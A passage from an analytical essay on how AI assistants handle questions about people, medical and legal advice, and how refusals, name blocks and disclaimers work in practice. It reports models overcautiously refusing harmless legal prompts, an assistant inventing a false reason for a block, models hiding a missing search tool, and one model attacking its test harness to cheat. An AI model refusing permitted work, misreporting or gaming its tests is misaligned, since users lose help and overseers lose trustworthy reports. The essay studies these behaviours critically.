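A common objection to these refusals is that a search engine supplies the same facts, so refusing inconveniences honest users and stops nobody. This is convincing for the tenant, who needs one public document from one court, but weaker for the address. If nine in ten stalkers could find the address elsewhere, the extra harm in the calculation would fall from $50,000 to $5,000, and the assistant should still refuse if more than about 1 in 1,000 people asking were stalkers.

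Another problem with the objection is that an assistant can save so much work. A determined person could always read years of someone's posts, compare the backgrounds of photos and work out where they live, but few people had the patience. An agent that searches, compares and compiles can make this easy enough to do to anyone. In OpenAI's Acme example, the clearest violation is an agent that collects employees' names from LinkedIn, guesses their email addresses, sends test messages to see which ones bounce, and looks up their homes on a city property map. Many of those steps use information that anyone can find.

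Current safeguards seem poorly suited to requests to identify people from scattered clues. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether agents would do this. When the researchers presented the task as ordinary analysis, no agent refused. When they asked openly for an identification, Claude 4.5 still almost never refused and usually succeeded. GPT-5 refused 25 percent of the time when given locations, times and a named target, and its success rate fell from 90 to 65 percent. When the clues were personal traits and preferences, it refused only about 5 percent of the time, even with a named target.

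A stalker who asks directly for a woman's address will therefore probably get a refusal, but one who uploads her posts and asks for an analysis of her routine may not. A rule based on how much information the assistant was assembling about one person would catch more of these requests but still let the tenant see a single court case. It would also stop some legitimate work, such as a journalist's investigation of a fraudster or a family's search for a missing relative, which an assistant often can't tell from stalking by the request alone.

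## Disclaimers and hedged answers

A company that lets its assistant answer a risky question can still protect itself by attaching a warning. This is usually better for the user than a refusal or a name block, provided the answer is still useful.

### What counts as a disclaimer

The interface may show a fixed notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is the same whether the user asks about a tumor or a recipe. The model may also write a caveat into the answer, such as that it is an AI and not a doctor. It may refer the user to a professional, which is advice and can be good or bad like any other advice. Sometimes the model qualifies an answer so heavily that it no longer answers the question.

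Researchers often count some of these together, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual test of answers to medical questions, has separate scales for deflection and liability hedging. A response scores worst for deflection when a referral replaces the answer, and worst for hedging when disclaimers dominate. An answer with several disclaimers can still explain the treatment, while a response that only refers the user to a doctor may contain no disclaimers at all.

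### One legal question, two answers

Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant that she lives in California and asks what she can do about a landlord who still has her deposit five weeks after she moved out. An assistant answering defensively tells her that rental law varies by place, that the assistant is not a lawyer, and that she should consult an attorney. All of this is true, but she has already said where she lives, and an attorney could cost more than the deposit.

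A useful answer includes the rule that a California landlord generally has 21 days to return a deposit or send an itemized list of deductions, so the tenant's landlord is probably late. It also includes the next steps, which are a letter demanding the money and then small claims court, where she won't need a lawyer. Its caveat is specific about what could make it wrong: the landlord may have mailed the list to her old address, so she should check before accusing him of missing the deadline.

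A specific caveat is more informative than a general one. Suppose an assistant gives 100 legal answers and 10 are wrong. If all 100 carry the same notice, the reader can only assume that each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Now suppose the assistant adds a caveat only when it detects a specific reason for doubt, and does so for 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. An answer with a caveat then has an 8 in 17 chance of being wrong, or 47 percent. An answer without one has a 2 in 83 chance, or about 2 percent, so the reader knows which answers to check first.

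Disclaimers help readers tell which answers to doubt only if they appear more often on answers that are wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about each eye emergency contained a disclaimer and how often those answers were potentially harmful. The disclaimers were about as informative as a notice on every answer, even though they looked like a judgment about the case.

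Models can write better caveats than that. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of mental health advice, examined 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for anxiety. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit, or said the drug was not a first choice.

### What a disclaimer does for the company

Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit, and Meta's lawyer pointed to one when Robby Starbuck first complained. If a user sues over bad advice instead, the company can argue that it told the user to check the answer, so the user should not have relied on it or was partly to blame for the result. The company mainly needs to show that it displayed the warning clearly, not that such warnings make people check.

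The protection has limits. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, a customer whose grandmother had died. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot said he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that the airline lost even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

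Air Canada was held liable even though a page on its website was correct, so a general warning about errors probably would not have protected it from liability either. But Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares, and had good reason to expect it to know them. A company such as OpenAI can more plausibly argue that users should check its chatbot's medical answers with someone else.

OpenAI may have to make that argument against Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida who sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. Winters says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his claim that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license.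 OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

ChatGPT's advice to Winters often came with spiritual guidance, according to the summary of his complaint in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* quotes one line: "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." If Winters's account is accurate, a general notice is a weak defense, because the advice contradicted it. A reader is likely to give a reassuring answer about his own symptoms more weight than a standard line at the bottom of the screen. Winters would still have to prove that he delayed treatment because of ChatGPT and that the delay harmed him.

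### Rules about professional advice

OpenAI's usage rules leave much of the responsibility for professional advice to its customers. *Do No Harm?* (2026) paraphrases them as forbidding personalized advice on health, law or finance "without appropriate qualifications or disclaimers", and as making developers responsible for complying with medical regulations. Under that wording, a disclaimer might be enough. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies are stricter. They forbid tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

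These rules govern how people use OpenAI's services, and its models still give advice. All 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested, including eight from OpenAI, named lisdexamfetamine as a treatment for binge-eating disorder. It is the only drug US regulators have approved for the condition.

Some laws require a disclaimer. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices to add one to clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. The messages must also explain how to reach a human. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this notice does not warn them about any particular error.

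Other laws restrict what the product can do or claim to be. A second California law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. Illinois went further in August 2025 and prohibited companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Saying "I am not a doctor" would help a company comply with the second California law but would not make an AI therapist legal in Illinois.

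### Have medical disclaimers disappeared?

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025. The test set had 500 medical questions that people often search for online, on topics from drug interactions to emergencies, along with 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. The researchers gave each question or image to each suitable model three times between February and April 2025, using developer interfaces.

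A disclaimer counted only if the model said that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. "Consult your physician" did not count. The 2022 model included such a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of its answers to the written questions. The rate fell to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for the 2024 models and 0.97 percent for the 2025 models.

The years are the models' release dates, and old and new models were tested at the same time. The 2022 figure comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline does not depend on which companies' models were included each year, because OpenAI's own rate fell to 16.5 percent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

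The result for images is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent for 2023 models to 1.05 percent for 2025 models. But their separate figures for the four 2025 models average about 10 percent, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8 percent of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about the other images.

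Newer studies that count referrals give a very different impression. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised the user to see a medical professional. The models recommended this more urgently when the symptoms were more urgent, so the referrals were not pure boilerplate. But three of the four models also told most people with low-urgency symptoms to see a professional, although the human raters considered online advice sufficient at first.

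Flathers and colleagues found that models recommended a professional in 85 percent of 35,055 answers about mental health and said they were not qualified in 11 percent. An AI judge did the counting, and it probably overcounted referrals. In a sample that human coders also checked, the judge found referrals in 85 percent of answers and the coders found them in only 74 percent. The table shows how seven of the models responded to prompts written in a patient's voice.

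| Model | Recommended a professional | Said it was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

The statement that Sharma and colleagues looked for has therefore become rare in many models, though not all, while answers to patients still almost always include a referral. This is probably an improvement for most users, who already know that ChatGPT is not a doctor but may not know that a symptom needs a doctor's attention.

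The wording of the request also makes a big difference, so no single percentage describes how cautious a model is. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, found disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers, but Sharma and colleagues found them in very few answers from the late-2024 versions of that model.

### Does legal risk predict hedging?

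If companies trained their models to hedge because of lawsuits, caveats should be most common where a mistake could do the most harm, and less common when the user is an expert. Some of the evidence fits this. Flathers and colleagues wrote three versions of each case, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and a patient. Models recommended a professional in 66 percent of answers to clinicians and 95 percent of answers to relatives and patients. But a careful doctor with no fear of lawsuits would also speak differently to a colleague than to a patient, so the difference does not show whether fear of lawsuits is the cause.

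Some cautious answers omit information. When the prompt asked only what the model would recommend for binge-eating disorder, models suggested lisdexamfetamine in 92 percent of answers to clinicians but 18 percent of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79 percent. A patient who did not know to ask about medication would usually not have been told about the approved drug, and no disclaimer would have shown that the answer left it out.

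Legal risk does not easily explain other evidence. A wrong answer about an emergency or a drug interaction can kill someone within hours, yet across all the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers appeared in only 4.8 percent of answers about emergencies and 2.5 percent of those about drug safety, compared with 14.1 percent of answers about symptoms and treatment.

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of advice on back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of answers to written questions but only 28 percent of answers about images. The rates for ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert fell to zero on the image questions. Interpreting a patient's scan is, if anything, closer to practicing medicine than answering a general question about back pain is.

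The differences within companies are also too large for legal risk to explain. Disclaimers became 60 times less common between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Google's exposure to lawsuits did not fall that much. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen models went from 91 percent to 4 percent. Training and style preferences are more likely explanations. A company may also feel that the fixed notice and its terms of use already give it most of the legal protection it can get, so it can drop repetitive caveats that annoy users. Fear of lawsuits probably explains the notice better than it explains what the model writes.

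### Why some models refuse lawyers

Training can also make a model refuse when weighing the legal risks would favor answering. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models that a law office could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They gave the models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defense lawyer or worked for a national supreme court.

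Models generally refused 2 to 20 times as often when the user claimed a legal role. The exception was Qwen 3, which refused 21 of the 1,000 prompts without the claim and not significantly more with it. Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often when the user claimed a legal role than when the prompt told them to ignore their content restrictions.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama 3.1 refused 18.8 percent of the paragraphs without the supreme court statement and 69.0 percent with it. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none either way, so only some models had this problem with real documents.

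A company worried about liability would have little reason to want this. A lawyer is better able than most users to check a legal answer, and the model's developer does not see prompts run on a private computer. The effect also varied by language. The supreme court statement raised Apertus's refusal rate for prompts about violence from 2 to 32 percent in French, but only from 1 to 2 percent in German. The developer's legal exposure could hardly differ that much between two languages of the same country.

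Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that these prompts already resemble ones that safety training teaches a model to refuse, and that mentioning a court is enough to trigger a refusal, but they do not settle on an exact mechanism. Legal worries may still have influenced the training, but the refusals do not appear to be based on an assessment of the risk in each case.

Larger models also refuse in ways that have little to do with the merits of a request. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations from seven model families with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a reasonable exception. One example was a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after identifying what was wrong with the rule. Some of this caution may be sensible, because breaking even a bad rule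 can get the user into trouble, but a model could explain that risk and still help.

### Do warnings change what people do?

A warning can make people rely on AI less without helping them tell good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, therefore measured both in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had chosen so that it was often wrong, and could change their answers. For cases where the advice differed from the first answer, the researchers calculated:

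Appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

Suppose someone follows 60 percent of good advice and 40 percent of bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. If a warning lowers those shares to 45 and 30 percent, the ratio is still 1.5, so the person has become more cautious but no better at spotting mistakes.

One group saw a fixed reminder to verify the information. It was the only one of three interventions that significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions. On the jar task, people gave the advice less weight, but the ratio did not improve. The reminder did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers on either task. Each person answered only four questions, so the experiment could not show whether the effect would last. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day.

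The wider evidence on disclaimers is mixed. In one experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, warnings made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they read. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better and helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues call such information promising but say the evidence is limited.

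Marking doubtful words is a less promising way to be specific. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but no better at detecting its errors. Showing it for relationships between pieces of information made them less likely to click links or search the web. People may assume from the markings that the AI has already done the checking. A highlighted word also doesn't explain what might be wrong with it, whereas the tenant's caveat about the old address does.

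A disclaimer could even increase trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and reports that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. This is weak evidence because the survey was small and its measure was odd, since people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who saw a bold one.

### Honest, cheap and easy to ignore

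The best argument for a general disclaimer is that it is true. Every current assistant makes mistakes, and a new user may not know that. The notice is easy to display and takes a second to read, and the user still gets an answer. For the tenant with the missing deposit, a disclaimer is clearly better than a refusal. Results on the logic questions in Bo's experiment suggest that a disclaimer can sometimes help people use good advice and reject bad advice.

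The main argument against the disclaimer is that it makes the user responsible for finding an error without indicating where the error might be. The tenant asked because she did not know the law, so telling her to verify the answer is little help without a link to the statute. A company can nevertheless cite the disclaimer after something goes wrong, even if it never changed what anyone did. Users who see the same caution on thousands of harmless answers may also skip it on an answer about a dangerous drug interaction.

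The law could also discourage companies from writing better caveats. If a court gives a standing notice as much weight as a specific warning, a company gains no extra protection by working out what its model is unsure about. A specific warning might help a plaintiff, who could cite "this may be a different person with the same name" as evidence that the system had detected a problem and still produced the accusation. Courts could reduce that risk by giving the company more credit for a clear statement of doubt next to the claim than for a general notice at the bottom of the page.

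## Weighing harm prevented against honesty and help lost

Stopping an assistant from talking about people is easier to justify if it often gets facts about them wrong. OpenAI's PersonQA test measures this directly, but a test the company used in 2026 mixes questions about people with questions about everything else.

### How often are assistants wrong about people?

OpenAI uses PersonQA, a set of questions about people that public information can answer, to measure how often a model answers correctly and how often it hallucinates. Anand, writing for the AI vendor AIMon, collected results from OpenAI's model cards. In 2025, GPT-4.5 answered 78 percent of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 19 percent. The smaller o4-mini answered 36 percent correctly and hallucinated on 48 percent. If it declined the rest, more than half of its answers were wrong. OpenAI retired both models from ChatGPT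 in 2026.

*FactNet* (2026) tested another retired ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, without web search. On English questions about relationships involving people and organizations, it answered wrongly 31.7 percent of the time and declined to answer only 2.5 percent. Across all kinds of question, its error rate was 22.4 percent in one group of languages and 44.1 percent in another.

Error rates with web search look much lower, although they come from a different kind of test. In 2025 OpenAI tested five reasoning models, with browsing enabled, on FActScore, which breaks a biography into separate claims and checks each one. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 1.0 to 5.7 percent.

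Even a 1 percent error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. If a biography contains 30 claims and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. At 5.7 percent per claim, it is about 83 percent. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. Fewer biographies would then contain an error, but some would contain many.

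The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test from these two. OpenAI ran Astra on old ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and measured how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at its fastest settings. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which models tend to hallucinate.

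This test is more realistic than a quiz, but it has no separate rate for statements about people. OpenAI also removed identifying details from the conversations. If that included the names of private individuals, we could learn very little from the test about false accusations against them.

### The problem with averages

A model with a low average error rate can still often be wrong about someone who is hardly mentioned online. Jung and Gonen cite several earlier studies that found that the rarer something is in a model's training data, the more likely the model is to invent facts about it. In their own tests, models treated made-up concepts much as they treated rare ones. Those tests did not include people, but the result fits what Kalai and colleagues proved about birthdays.

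Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 percent of questions about people concern well-known ones, and the assistant gets 1 percent of those wrong. The other 5 percent concern little-known people, and it gets 20 percent of those wrong. The average error rate is just under 2 percent, but the rate for little-known people is about ten times the average. Slightly more than half of all the wrong answers are about little-known people, even though users rarely ask about them.

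Researchers can partly correct for this by reporting results separately for famous and obscure subjects. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) sorted subjects in Chinese Wikipedia this way, with dividing lines at 1,000 and 100,000 monthly page views. But anyone with a Wikipedia article is better documented than Arve Hjalmar Holmen was when ChatGPT accused him of murder. Testing what chatbots say about people like him would need volunteers who could check the answers about themselves.

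An average also gives a wrong birth year the same weight as an invented conviction. A company could improve its score considerably by correcting actors' birth dates, without reducing the risk of false accusations. Judging a name block requires knowing how often the assistant makes serious false accusations, which neither PersonQA nor the Astra test measures.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

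Some of the measures in use look hard to defend by the standards both companies have published for how their models should behave.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic considers the risk of refusing too much to be as real as the risk of being harmful or dishonest, though it accepts that refusing is sometimes worth it. The overcautious habits it wants Claude to avoid include adding needless caveats, citing unlikely harms as a reason to refuse, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

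Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about declining. Claude does not always have to give its reasons, but it should not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best. Even when a business using Claude has restricted what it can discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

Under that rule, ChatGPT could have told users that it would not discuss the Italian regulator Guido Scorza, and it would not have had to reveal that he had made a privacy request.

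OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and transparency require the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When users asked ChatGPT about "David Mayer", it invented a reason for a block it knew nothing about, which fails that standard.

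Earlier changes to the Spec also concern refusals. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company replaced its refusal style in September 2025 with "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can instead of simply refusing. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises is useful for a question like "What was she convicted of?", where the safest honest answer is that the model knows of no conviction.

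Privacy is one of the few areas where OpenAI still wants firm rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz considers the Spec's new emphasis on private information and legal compliance a bad change, because OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm. For someone hiding from a stalker, though, protecting an address may also prevent an attack.

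OpenAI has some evidence of progress on honesty. In one test, it gave models a task that would normally need web search but made the search tool unavailable. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Astra failed to mention the missing tool one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. When users ask about a person, they will trust an accusation more if they wrongly believe the assistant searched the news. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats.

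These standards mainly govern the model. Even if the model followed every rule about honesty, ChatGPT's separate name filter could still replace its answer with a misleading error. OpenAI describes some commitments in the Spec as covering deployment as well as the model's behavior, so it could apply the same standard to its filters. It would make little sense to exempt the error messages that users see in place of the model's answers.

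### How much weight can legal risk have?

Anthropic allows Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own conduct would cause the company. Beyond that, it does not want Claude to give Anthropic's interests special weight when informing or advising people. If Claude would normally help with a critical news story, for instance, it should help equally well when the story is about Anthropic.

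The opening of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) includes legal protection for the company among its aims. OpenAI says the opening is not a direct instruction to the model, but it also wants the opening to help resolve ambiguity about how the rules apply, so legal risk could still affect borderline cases.

Neither company says how much the risk of a lawsuit should count against a useful answer. Often this doesn't matter, because an assistant that avoids inventing a crime protects the person, the user and the company. It matters more when a tenant asks whether a landlord has been sued for keeping deposits. The company runs a small risk if the assistant names the wrong landlord, but the tenant could lose hundreds of dollars without the answer. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude could consider that risk, but refusing would be hard to justify when it could check the address and link to the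 court record instead.

We can also learn little from the documents about decisions the companies make outside them. For example, a lawyer can ask an engineer to add a name to a filter, which works regardless of the model's judgment.

### Do defensive habits spread?

Anthropic has another reason to avoid defensive rules. It believes that training a model in a narrow behavior can change how the model understands itself more generally. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this would not help that person. Claude might learn from such training that it is the kind of AI that cares more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs, and could then act that way in conversations about other subjects.

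If this is right, boilerplate hedging does more harm than taking up a few seconds of users' time. A model that has learned to protect itself might also hide its mistakes or refuse difficult but legitimate work.

Decent evidence suggests that refusals can spread beyond the cases a developer intended. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to refuse questions about certain people, it stopped answering questions about almost everyone unless they added a safeguard. Kucherenko and colleagues found that mentioning a defense lawyer or a court could make small models refuse harmless prompts far more often.

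But neither study shows a model becoming more self-protective. In Liu's experiment, the damage was mostly limited to questions about people. A simpler explanation is that the model learned too broad a rule, such as "refuse when a question names someone". The legal refusals could likewise have occurred because harmless legal questions resemble the dangerous ones used in safety training.

The evidence from medical advice also weighs against a strong version of Anthropic's claim. Recent models almost always tell patients to see a professional, yet they rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests such as XSTest. If referring people to doctors made models defensive about everything, they would probably refuse more often. But most of those referrals may have been good advice, and Anthropic is worried about referrals that don't help the user.

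OpenAI's work on Astra suggests that good behavior can also carry over to situations outside training. OpenAI penalized cheating whenever it arose during training, then tested the model on hacking exercises so difficult that it might attack the testing system to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4 percent of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra made none. OpenAI had not built training exercises to resemble this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra learned to avoid cheating more generally. However, the two models differed in many other ways, and OpenAI cautions that Astra may not stay within every limit in real use.

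Researchers could test Anthropic's claim directly by training two copies of the same model, one to recommend a professional in every emotional conversation and the other to do so only when it would help the user. They could then ask both to admit errors, help with unrelated sensitive questions, and report failures in their own work. If the first copy were less honest or less helpful than the second on those tasks, the claim would have much stronger support. Without such a result, the claim is a plausible but unproven reason for caution about defensive training.

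This uncertainty gives output filters one advantage over trained refusals. A filter sits outside the model, so adding a name to it doesn't change the model. OpenAI could remove "Brian Hood" from its list without worrying that the block had changed ChatGPT's other answers.

### One test for every measure

The next table compares the measures by what they prevent, what users lose, whether users learn the true reason for a missing or cautious answer, and whether the person named can challenge the result. European regulators can hear complaints about any of these measures, so the last column covers only what the company itself could offer.

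| Measure | Harm it stops | Answers it removes | Does the user get the truth about why? | Can the person named appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | False claims that include the name, in products with the filter | Everything about the person, and about others with that name | Not in ChatGPT, which displayed an error | OpenAI announced no way to get a name unblocked |
| Filter for one false claim | That accusation, though it may miss rewordings | A few harmless mentions | Yes, if the message explains that the claim is false | Easily, since the company has a specific claim to review |
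| Refusal to give private details | Stalking, harassment and exposure | Some harmless requests for contact details | Usually, if the model cites privacy | There is little to appeal, unless the person wants to be found |
| Refusal to discuss private people at all | Invented accusations as well as exposure | Court records and other useful public facts | Often unclear, because privacy and legal fear sound alike | Difficult, because no individual decision exists to reverse |
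| General disclaimer | Little, unless it makes the user check | None | Yes, but only that errors are possible | The person can report the false statement, which remains visible |
| Answer from cited sources | Claims that reliable sources contradict | Few, if the assistant searches well | Yes, if the sources support the answer | The person can ask the publisher or the AI company for a correction |
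| "I don't know" | Guesses about people | Some facts the model could have given correctly | Yes, if the model really lacks the information | The person can point the company to a reliable source |

The name block is the least honest measure, mainly because of its error message. OpenAI could have replaced that message with an honest one, but users still would not have gotten the blocked answers.

Appeals are harder to arrange. Jonathan Zittrain never asked for a block on his name and learned of it from his students, so a form on OpenAI's website would not have helped him before then. A company can't easily notify everyone called David Mayer. But it could put a link beside the refusal for anyone who believes the block is a mistake, and have a person review the requests. People who share the name would then have the same right to complain as the person the company meant to protect.

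When an assistant broadly refuses to discuss private people, the company can't fix the problem for one person by removing a name from a list, because nobody was excluded individually. To help a landscaper whose business the assistant won't describe, the company would have to change the general rule or retrain the model, and one complaint is unlikely to persuade it to do either.

### The case for acting fast

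Blunt measures compare poorly in the table, but the table doesn't account for time. An invented criminal accusation can ruin someone immediately, while a reliable correction may take weeks. The person may not know who has read the accusation, and so can't contact them to deny it. One of Wolf River's customers canceled a contract even after hearing that the accusation was false. By contrast, a user who gets no answer can usually look elsewhere.

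Precise fixes can also miss new false claims that blocking a name would stop. Robby Starbuck says Meta AI first placed him at the January 6 riot and later described him as promoting Holocaust denial. A filter for the riot claim would not have caught the second one. If a company knows its assistant keeps inventing new accusations against someone, blocking the name may be the only quick way to stop all of them in a given product. The block has to cover both the voice feature and the website, and Meta's apparently did not.

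Suppose, again with invented figures, that 220 people a day ask an assistant about a man. Twenty get a false accusation, each of which does him $20 of harm, and the other 200 get an accurate answer worth $0.50 to each of them. Blocking his name for the 60 days it takes to build a better fix prevents $24,000 of harm and costs users $6,000, so it is clearly worthwhile even though it blocks 10 accurate answers for every false one.

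Once the better fix works, the block prevents no further harm but still costs users $100 a day. After another 180 days, those costs cancel out the entire $18,000 benefit. OpenAI blocked Hood's name for much longer than that.

Urgency therefore justifies a temporary block much better than a permanent one. But once the block has stopped the complaints, the company has little reason to finish the slower work of replacing it. An expiry date could help, because someone would have to test the current model before renewing the block. If the model no longer repeated the accusation, even when questions were worded differently or asked in the voice version, the company could unblock the person's name and keep a narrower filter for the original claim.
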